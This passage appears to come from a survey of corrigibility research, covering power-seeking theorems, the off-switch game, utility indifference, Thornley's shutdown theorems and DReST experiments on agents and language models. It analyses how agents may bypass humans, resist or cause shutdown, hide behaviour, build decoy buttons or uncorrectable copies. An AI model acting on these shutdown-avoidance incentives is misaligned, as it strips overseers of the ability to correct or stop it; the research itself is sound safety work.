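In an online exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has written on AI alignment, argued that it was misguided to study optimal policies at all. He said an optimal human would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner compared the objection to telling a physicist with a model of a spherical cow that real cows aren't spheres. He argued that it is easier to start with the simple case and then ask which real-world differences matter.

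Ngo replied that some simplifications change what is being modelled so much that the model's predictions are about something else. He described an optimal policy as a cheat sheet that lists the right move for every state. A skilled agent has to work out what to do with limited computation, so an optimal policy resembles skill only in very simple cases. On this view, by assuming optimal policies, the theorems idealise the mechanism they are meant to isolate.

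Turner answered that a capable agent need not be optimal to notice that it can do better by avoiding shutdown. Even without knowing how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game, we can predict that he will not let a novice checkmate him in two moves. This is a fair answer to the complaint about optimality, and the theorem about retargetable agents later gave it a formal basis. Turner's reply does not address Ngo's other point, that the goals agents learn may be distributed very differently from reward functions. For example, neural networks might be much better at learning rules of conduct than at learning to plan towards outcomes.

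Turner later conceded the argument about optimal policies. In a note added to the exchange, he called Ngo "very right" and wrote that ignoring the point had made his own work much less useful. He has also said that the first paper wrongly treats reward as a trained agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward afterwards.

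He still defends the theorems, but he now applies them to an agent's internal utility function, defined over the concepts it plans with, rather than to the reward function that engineers write. On this reading, they describe the default incentives of agents that choose between plans by how many diamonds or paperclips each would produce. He also thinks the retargetability paper, unlike the first, might apply to realistic agents. This position is more defensible, but it makes the theorems depend on a trained network having such a utility function, which researchers would have to find.

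### Which of the four claims they reach

The theorems establish the existence claim, which the warehouse example had already established for one reward function. They also establish a prevalence claim, provided one states the population of reward functions and how they are weighted. In the fork example, if we take any list of rewards for the final states and give equal weight to every way of reassigning them, the assignments that make Off the best choice for a patient agent never outnumber those that make a room the best choice. This improves on a single example because it shows that nobody has to pick an unusual reward to get an agent that avoids shutdown. Dreamland shows that the same method can favour the harmless option if we describe the environment differently.

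The theorems do not prove the training claim. Krakovna and Kramar come closest, but they rely on assumptions about how an agent acquires its goal, and nobody has derived those assumptions from the way engineers train neural networks.

A claim about a particular system needs evidence from that system, though the theorems help show what to look for. If a system resists shutdown because staying on helps it complete its task, it should still resist when given a different ordinary task, but not when shutting down is the best way to complete the task. There would be no particular reason to expect this pattern from a system that resists because it is imitating stories about defiant robots.

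## The off-switch game and failures of deference

Every agent in the power-seeking theorems knows what it is maximising, so an operator who reaches for the off switch gives it no new information about its goal and can only hinder it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead studied a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what she values. They proved that such a robot can have a positive reason to leave its off switch enabled.

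### Three moves and a short proof

The robot moves first. It can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot gets whatever the human gets, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*. The human knows *U* and, if she is rational, allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0.

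Deferring to a rational human therefore pays the larger of *U* and 0, and the proof takes two lines:

max(*U*, 0) ≥ *U* and max(*U*, 0) ≥ 0, whatever *U* is.

So E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side of the second line is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better. So the robot never loses in expectation by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

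Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.9) | If the action is bad (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 9 |

The robot is 90% sure that the action is good, but it still does better by asking.

Uncertainty has this effect only because the robot can learn from the human's answer. With nobody to ask, it would go ahead as if the action were certain to be worth 7. The answer also has to depend on *U*. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 3.5. The interruption tile in the warehouse is like this random switch, because it stops the agent half the time however good the agent's plan is.

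### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

This falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, and the robot then bypasses the human.

The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. Let *G* be what the good outcomes contribute to the expected value of acting (here 9) and *L* what the bad ones subtract (here 2). A robot that would otherwise act defers only if *e* is below *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the good outcome has a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold drops from 18% to about 2%. A sufficiently confident robot will bypass the human however rarely she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot that is certain of *U* has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human.

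*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Bypassing a human is sometimes the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot make a robot as uncertain as possible to secure its deference without making it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level made it more likely to defer but reduced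 its usefulness, and the reduction was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The original game has only one round and no penalty for asking the human. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines both assumptions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot serves a human whose reward it must infer. An agent is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate whether they do.) In the example, deferring to an infallible human gains the robot 2 points, so it stops asking if each question loses it more than 2. With further rounds, switching off also ends the robot's chance to be useful later. If its future work is worth *V* and the human considers only the present action, the robot bypasses her once *V* exceeds 20. Above that value, a human who looked ahead would leave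 the robot on too, so the failure also depends on her short-sightedness.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, which is that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's answer. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, but the robot could disable its off switch and run a test that errs 5% of the time. Deferring is worth 7.9 and relying on the test is worth 8.45, so the robot disables the switch, even though it is as uncertain as before.

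### A wrong model of what the human wants

So far the robot's beliefs about *U* have been accurate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, supposes that its programmers have made a mistake. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code changes the risky action's value to 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says. In half of these cases θ is 1 and she loses 50. These losses lower her average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

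Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing.

The same mistake changes the result in the earlier example. If the robot reads the loss of 20 as a gain of 20, it expects 11 from acting and 11(1 − *e*) from deferring, so it bypasses any human who might make a mistake. The robot is still uncertain whether the action is worth 10 or 20, but neither value gives it a reason to stop.

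A wrong prior can do similar damage without any sign error. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 0.999 when the true figure is 0.9, it bypasses anyone who errs more than about 0.2% of the time. For a human who errs 1% of the time, deferring would earn her an average of 8.89, but the robot acts without consulting her and earns her an average of 7.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Smitha Milli and colleagues see a robot's readiness to overrule people as a feature, while Carey sees it as a bug. Overruling people helps if the robot's model of them is accurate, because the robot then corrects their mistakes. But operators need an off switch most when they suspect that the model is wrong.

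Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted the orders, and keeps obeying if the predictions were poor. Carey gave a counterexample in which the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. The robot predicts every order perfectly during the trial, so it passes the check and then carries out the bad action forever.

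Freedman and Gleave reply to Carey that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, though they grant that some methods are more fragile than others. This is true, but an off switch is meant for cases where something has been implemented wrongly. Carey would therefore prefer shutdown to depend on a small module whose code engineers can verify. In his game, hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command restores a positive average payoff of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the states where the command applies, and the axiomatic results on shutdown concern attempts to remove the robot's incentive to do so.

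### Private information on both sides

Deference can also fail when the human is rational and the robot's model is correct. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. In the paper's example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows her operating system's version, and the robot knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

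| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human has to decide from the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which gives an overall average of 1.

The pair can do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she can safely refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, the highest possible without other communication. Under this plan the robot acts without asking her half the time, even though neither makes a mistake and both want the same thing.

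Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's information adds nothing to the human's, as in the original game, the robot always defers under some optimal plan. They also prove that if the human's information adds nothing to the robot's, the robot never defers under some optimal plan. In the cases between, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks a human who can see only the first digit. When she can see the whole number, under the best plan it runs one of the two types of code without asking.

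One remedy is to let the robot tell the human what it knows. In the original file example, she could then make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of 2. But when the robot can choose from only a limited set of messages, adding one more to the set can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These plans maximise the human's payoff, but they may still be failures. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a cause for concern. This is a fair argument, but it reintroduces Carey's assumption that the robot has the wrong objective. Garber and colleagues also leave open whether situations like their examples are common in the real world.

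*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards for safety and for the task, and the safety rewards always take priority. A robot would then defer because of this ranking, even when deferring doesn't raise the expected payoff. This may lower the average payoff, since a robot that always asked in the file example would give up an average of three-quarters of a point.

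### The decision theory behind the proof

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the premises that the robot maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and has perfect access to the human's preferences. Neth tests the third premise with an example in which an assistant called Rob decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking an infallible Alice first has an expected value of 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of misleading him, Rob does better to book without asking. Alice could mislead him despite being careful, because people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

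Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deference to the general principle that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth shows that deference nevertheless can. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, suppose the human errs 20% of the time. After she refuses, the action still has a 69% chance of being good and an expected value of about 0.8. A robot free to choose after hearing her answer would lose nothing by listening, but it would go ahead whether she approved or refused.

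The premise about updating matters for a robot that keeps the final decision. Correct updating means conditionalization, which replaces the probability of each claim with its probability given the new evidence. Neth points out that this is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it, and a sophisticated system would know that about itself. Suppose the human never errs but the robot thinks it has a probability *q* of drawing the wrong conclusion from her answer. Asking is then worth 9 − 11*q*, so the robot has the same reason to act without asking as it would if she were the one who erred.

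This premise and expected utility are both unnecessary if the human is infallible and her answer takes effect automatically. Deferring is then at least as good as acting or switching off for every value of *U*, so any decision rule that favours an option that is never worse and sometimes better will select deferring.

Attitudes to risk matter once answers can mislead. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20, and the human errs 20% of the time. Deferring yields +10 with probability 0.4, 0 with probability 0.5 and −20 with probability 0.1, which averages 2. One of the alternatives Neth discusses is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A simple version starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Deferring is then worth

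−20 + 0.9² × 20 + 0.4² × 10 = −2.2,

so the robot switches itself off instead of asking. This poses no threat to the off switch, but the robot has still not left the decision to the human.

### How likely and how serious the failures are

Neth accepts that a robot might defer most of the time, but says this is not enough to prove it safe, because one failure could be irreversible. He sees no good reason to think failures would be extremely rare, given how often people send misleading signals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), discussing related theorems, objects that showing an agent sometimes disobeys falls far short of showing that it would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it not to.

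The game's arithmetic partly supports this objection. A robot with accurate beliefs bypasses the human only when this is better for her on average, and it becomes more inclined to ask her or switch itself off as the possible loss grows. It can still cause harm through bad luck, but a robot that regularly does great harm by refusing to defer must be wrong about what she wants or how likely the harm is. The sign error Carey describes is therefore more worrying than the private information in Garber and colleagues' work.

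Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants a guarantee: a proof that rests on strong assumptions may cover few real systems, but assumptions weak enough to cover many systems prove little. The original theorem shows that a robot can defer to a rational human when it is uncertain about that human's utility. The later models show that uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference, which takes only one counterexample to establish. None of these results establishes which conditions hold in practice. Finding out would require measuring how often people approve things they do not want, and what a trained system expects them to do. It would also require evidence that the system weighs options in roughly the way the models assume. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule.

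## Impossibility theorems about correctable agents and how they are escaped

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it expects to learn what the human wants, and a mistake in its model of her can remove that reason. Slightly older work studies whether engineers can build an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone even when its goal is wrong and it expects to learn nothing from anyone. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator unless it did not care about the explosion.

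### Two utility functions and a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this idea into a small model. An agent acts, its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, *U*<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes, and another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the resulting agent meets five conditions:

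1. It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>.

The obvious combination uses *U*<sub>S</sub> after a press and *U*<sub>N</sub> otherwise, but it works only if shutting down has the right value. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance of a press. By giving up one point of work, the agent can trick the programmers so that the chance falls to 10% or rises to 90%. If shutdown is worth *c*, the agent's options have these expected values:

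| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Make a press less likely | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Make a press more likely | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

The agent tries to prevent a button press if *c* is below 7.75 and tries to cause one if *c* is above 10.25. If the trick loses the agent nothing, only a *c* of exactly 10 is safe, and only until the agent's prospects change. For example, an indifferent agent that then wins the lottery has a new reason to stay on.

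Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, keeps the two sides equal automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, an agent whose first action is *a* receives an extra payment after a press:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*].

This gives the agent the utility it would have expected from *U*<sub>N</sub> without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from *U*<sub>S</sub>. Its overall expected utility is then E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*], whatever the chance of a press, so it gains nothing by changing that chance.

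The construction fails in a toy case with a coin. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent's expected payoff given no press is 10. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition. If a device already presses the button on heads, the agent removes the device, which violates the second. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever it is unlucky, so that the programmers press the button.

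Utility indifference also fails the fourth condition. For example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines obey shutdown commands, because the extra utility it receives offsets any loss under *U*<sub>S</sub>. The agent can therefore obey a shutdown command while its machines keep running, which is why *Human Control* (2023) models the decision to obey separately from whether the system and its subagents have shut down.

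These are failures of particular proposals. Soares and colleagues write that perhaps no simple combination of the two functions can meet all five conditions, but they do not prove it. They suggest that a different way of reasoning about what would happen if the button were not pressed might solve the coin problem. They expect the machinery problem to be harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique.

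### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes an axiomatic approach in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He wants an agent that shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems also cover agents that do not maximise a utility function.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions describing a possible life of the agent. The agent compares lotteries over trajectories. For two such lotteries, *X* ≽ *Y* means the agent weakly prefers *X* to *Y*. It strictly prefers *X* (*X* ≻ *Y*) if *X* ≽ *Y* holds but *Y* ≽ *X* does not, and it is indifferent (*X* ~ *Y*) if both hold. If neither holds, it has a preferential gap.

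In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, which gives a probability *g* of a press, try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. Its choice affects nothing else. Let *P* be the lottery the agent expects if the button is pressed and *Q* the lottery it expects if not. The conditions of all three theorems are as follows.

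| Condition | In words | In symbols | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other options do not affect how the agent compares two lotteries | If *X* ≽ *Y* in one option set, then in all | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over from one comparison to the next | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and judges its present actions accordingly | Preventing gives *fP* + (1 − *f*)*Q*, and so on | 1 |
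| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Trying to influence the button does not matter in itself | *t* ~ *t*′ if the trajectories differ only in such attempts | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference | If *X* ~ *Y*, then *pX* + *qY* + *rZ* ~ *p*′*X* + *q*′*Y* + *rZ* | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent wants a higher chance of what it prefers | For *p* > *q*, *X* ≻ *Y* exactly when *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Y* | 1 |
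| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Only the utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter | *t* ~ *t*′ if the trajectories match in both | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will give up some utility now for enough later | (*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*) ≻ (*i*, *j*) ≻ (*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*) | 3 |

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers *Q* to *P* tries to prevent a press, because doing so moves probability from *P* to *Q*. An agent that prefers *P* to *Q* tries to cause a press.

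An agent with no preference between *P* and *Q* would be safe, but the second theorem shows that for an agent with complete preferences, any change to either lottery that matters to the agent ends this neutrality. Suppose the agent lacks a preference between *X* and *Y*, and *X*⁺ is an improvement on *X*. Then it must prefer *X*⁺ to *Y*:

1. By Completeness, *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*. If only one of these held, the agent would have a preference, so both hold.
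2. Since *X*⁺ ≽ *X* and *X* ≽ *Y*, Transitivity gives *X*⁺ ≽ *Y*.
3. Suppose *Y* ≽ *X*⁺ were also true. Since *X* ≽ *Y*, Transitivity would give *X* ≽ *X*⁺, which contradicts *X*⁺ ≻ *X*.
4. So *Y* ≽ *X*⁺ is false, and *X*⁺ ≻ *Y*.

Given Option Set Independence, we can compare lotteries without specifying which other options are available. The same reasoning applies to worse versions of *X* and to better or worse versions of *Y*.

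Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, and in either case it discovers between 0 and 5 facts. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, because each short life can tie with at most one long life. In at least 30 pairs, then, it prefers one life to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

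The first theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering, and the third removes that assumption. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at step two than 50 at step one, and does not care whether it shuts down at step two or spends that step discovering nothing. It then prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown), so it will give up 50 facts at step one to still be running at step two. It will make this trade whenever its discount factor γ is above 50/101, or about 0.5. With γ = 0.99, it would give up as many as 99 facts.

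Thornley concludes that useful agents that meet these conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press, even when they must give something up to do so. The proofs establish the preferences, but "often" is a judgement about the situations such agents will face. The 30 pairs out of 36 are possible comparisons, and a real agent might meet few of them or be unable to act on its preference.

### Choosing which condition to give up

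An engineer can read the theorems as a list of conditions, at least one of which a correctable agent must violate. Thornley points out that we can be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than we are that it violates at least one of these conditions. For each condition, he asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would keep the agent safe. In his first look at the list, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

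Economists have used an impossibility theorem in this way before. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive social ranking. He proved that no such rule can at once respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how individuals rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Work on relaxing these conditions became a large part of social choice theory. For example, majority voting works if people's preferences all fall along a single dimension in a suitable way. And if one person's utility can be compared with another's, utilities can be added up.

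Another way to escape Arrow's theorem is to drop the requirement that social indifference be transitive. Society can then rank *X* above *Y* only when somebody prefers *X* and nobody prefers *Y*, and treat every other pair as tied. Under this rule, *X* and *Y* can remain tied even after *Y* improves, which the second shutdown theorem rules out for an agent with complete preferences. But the rule also gives everyone a veto, so society often cannot decide.

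A committee can simply adopt a new voting rule, but engineers have to train a preference into an agent and then check whether the agent has it. Some of Thornley's conditions are also poor candidates to give up, because an agent that violated them would be useless. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty.

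Making the agent impatient is more realistic, but any impatience makes it less useful. With γ = 0.1, the fact-finding agent would give up at most 10 facts now to keep running and find 101 at the next step, but it would also pass up 101 facts at the next step for 11 now. Designers would then have to make sure that interfering with the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

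Giving up Option Set Independence is not strange in itself. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes an apple when the bowl holds several but leaves the last one. Thornley notes that agents with Armstrong's correction also violate this condition, so the coin and building site examples show the problems that this particular violation causes.

The most natural condition to drop is that the agent does not mind manipulating its button. Thorstad thinks many agents would have no reason to meet it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something off the ground but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human preferences could similarly want to keep working but still prefer obeying an order to stop over defying it. As in the off-switch game, the order is also evidence that carrying on might be a mistake.

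Thornley had already considered training agents to be averse to manipulation, but he doubts that engineers could be sure the aversion was general or strong enough. An agent could hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten people, make a decoy button, or build copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training against each of these methods might produce only a set of separate aversions that don't cover other methods, and a large enough opportunity might outweigh them all. Soares and colleagues had compared penalties for manipulation to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

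Much of the disagreement between Thorstad and Thornley is about how much assurance is necessary. Thorstad is concerned with how likely catastrophe is, and a strong but imperfect aversion could make it unlikely without giving Thornley the guarantee he is looking for. Thorstad's argument also relies on the agent caring about what people want, and engineers want a shutdown button partly in case it doesn't.

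### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives up Completeness and proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent may prefer a long trajectory with five facts to an equally long one with four, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

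He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it always chooses *X*, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. In his example, someone wavers between pistachio and mint ice cream. They still waver when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they always take mint with chips over plain mint. They would stop wavering if the shop added raisins to the mint, but a POST agent's lack of preference has to survive every improvement or worsening, however large.

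Outside toy problems, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it stops, so it chooses between lotteries over many lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with further conditions, makes the agent neutral, which roughly means that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. When two options *X* and *Y* leave the same lengths possible, a neutral agent chooses *X* if it is better than *Y* given some length and no worse given any other, even if *Y* makes the agent more likely to run for a long time.

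Ordinary reinforcement learning works against POST, because every MDP has an optimal policy with no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore tested a reward function called DReST, which gives less reward for a length the agent has already chosen in a series of runs. In a simplified version with two runs, a perfect run gets 1, or 0.9 if the agent repeats the first run's length. Always choosing the same length gets 1.9 in total. The agent cannot observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate on purpose, but choosing by coin toss gets it 1.95 on average.

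*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used DReST to train neural networks on grids where an agent collects coins and can delay its shutdown by stepping on a button. The neutrality score is 0 if an agent always picks the same episode length and 1 if it picks each of the two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it picks. On grids they had not seen, the agents scored as follows:

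| Learning algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An agent that picked one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75 on neutrality. The gain in usefulness appeared only on new grids. On the training grids, the agents with the ordinary reward did better, so DReST may have helped mainly by reducing overfitting.

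For language models, the researchers wrote prompts that let the model choose when it would be shut down and whether to do better or worse work. An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* reported that the order of the options had partly caused the earlier results, and gave new figures for four larger models. After DReST training, these models scored at least 0.99 on usefulness and between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 on neutrality after ordinary fine-tuning.

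They also tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down, a choice the models had not been trained on. In one prompt, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, where it would score 9. It can write a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but the time this takes lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent refuses to write it because its work would score lower whether shutdown came early or late.

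Models trained with DReST gave something up for such changes less often than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, by 5 to 20 percentage points. When influencing shutdown had only a small expected benefit, the difference was 17 to 27 points. These results are encouraging, but neutrality requires that models never make this trade. The models were also choosing between options in a prompt and faced no actual shutdown.

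Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform much worse. In one of the training prompts, an analysis can score 5 with an early shutdown or 9 with a late one. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability averages 7 but still receives the maximum usefulness score. It would still choose this way if the late analysis were worth 1,000. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected score is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would prefer the later shutdown, and such agents are liable to resist being shut down.

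Thornley replies that a neutral agent in the real world behaves as if it were certain it could not affect when it shuts down, so it can still work well until then. This answers much of the objection, because few real tasks offer a direct choice of lifespan. But some of the problem remains, because if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot would not spend a minute recharging even if that would let it finish its job.

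Neutrality also brings back a version of the coin problem. Suppose the agent gets its 10 points for heads only if it is still running after the toss, and the programmers might press the shutdown button anyway. An arm that presses the button on tails would raise the agent's expected score from 5 to 10 if it keeps running, and leave it at zero if it is shut down. A neutral agent would therefore build the arm if it takes no resources to build. One reply is that the operators would probably notice the arm, because the agent would not give up anything to hide it. POST also covers only shutdown. Thornley sets aside the broader requirements that an agent repair its safety measures and keep any agents it builds correctable.

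### Whether a capable agent would complete its preferences

The usual argument for Completeness is that an agent without it can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the fact-finding agent has a long life with five facts. It has no preference between this and a short life with three facts, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short life and a long life with four facts, so it may swap again. It then has a long life with four facts instead of five. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and some argue that a capable agent would foresee it and complete its preferences to avoid it.

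Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting a long life with fewer facts than one it has already given up. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson considers this irrational, because it makes preferences depend on the past. Thornley only cares whether an agent can behave this way, since he is designing a machine, not defining rationality. His reply seems right, and it defeats the claim that capable agents must have complete preferences, but it doesn't show that a trained agent will stick to such a plan.

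Real systems may come close to Completeness for more ordinary reasons than avoiding money pumps. Before the new training, the four language models had neutrality scores between 0.03 and 0.23, so they nearly always chose the same length when given the same prompt. The better work offered with a late shutdown probably explains this better than money pumps do. Completeness, the condition Thornley wants to give up, therefore described the models fairly accurately on these prompts, and it took deliberate training to change that.

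### A safety layer and a ranking of objectives

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps the agent a utility maximiser but adds a safety layer that counteracts its incentive to resist when authorised people change its goals. Using a detailed model of agents that can reason about preserving their own utility functions, Holtman proves that the layer works as intended in a large set of "non-hostile universes". These agents also acquire an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, whereas the agent that Soares and colleagues studied would give up nothing to stay correctable.

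Holtman's solution is restricted to universes that are not hostile. Hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and he leaves open some problems about how an agent should fail gracefully after a successful attack. Engineers would also need an agent whose utility function they can modify, and current training methods do not produce networks with an explicit utility function.

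Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five separate objectives, from highest to lowest: deference, keeping people's access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. This design drops the condition that the agent is indifferent to manipulating its button. Because the task reward has a limit, the weights can be set so far apart that no gain on a lower objective makes up for a loss on a higher one. A large enough penalty on the warehouse button would work the same way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such a ranking with gaps in the agent's preferences.

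Nayebi proves exact corrigibility for a single round of the off-switch game with private information. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, Nayebi only bounds the probability that a safety property is violated. The bound holds even if the agent's learned objectives have a mean-squared error of up to ε and its planning is only within ε of optimal.

Learned objectives make the result more realistic, but they also bring back Thornley's worry about generality. An objective that is off by 1 in one situation in 10,000, and correct in the rest, has a mean squared error of only 0.0001. That low average gives little assurance of safety if the one situation is an unusual way of disabling the switch and the agent has a reason to look for such a way.

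Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent modified by attackers will ever disobey. The modified agent could be any program, including one that disobeys only if some calculation eventually finishes. A method that could decide this for every agent could also decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The question is decidable over a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi shows that a randomised procedure can efficiently certify safety for those steps, though not for anything the agent does afterwards.

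## Theorems on proxy rewards and unhackable reward functions

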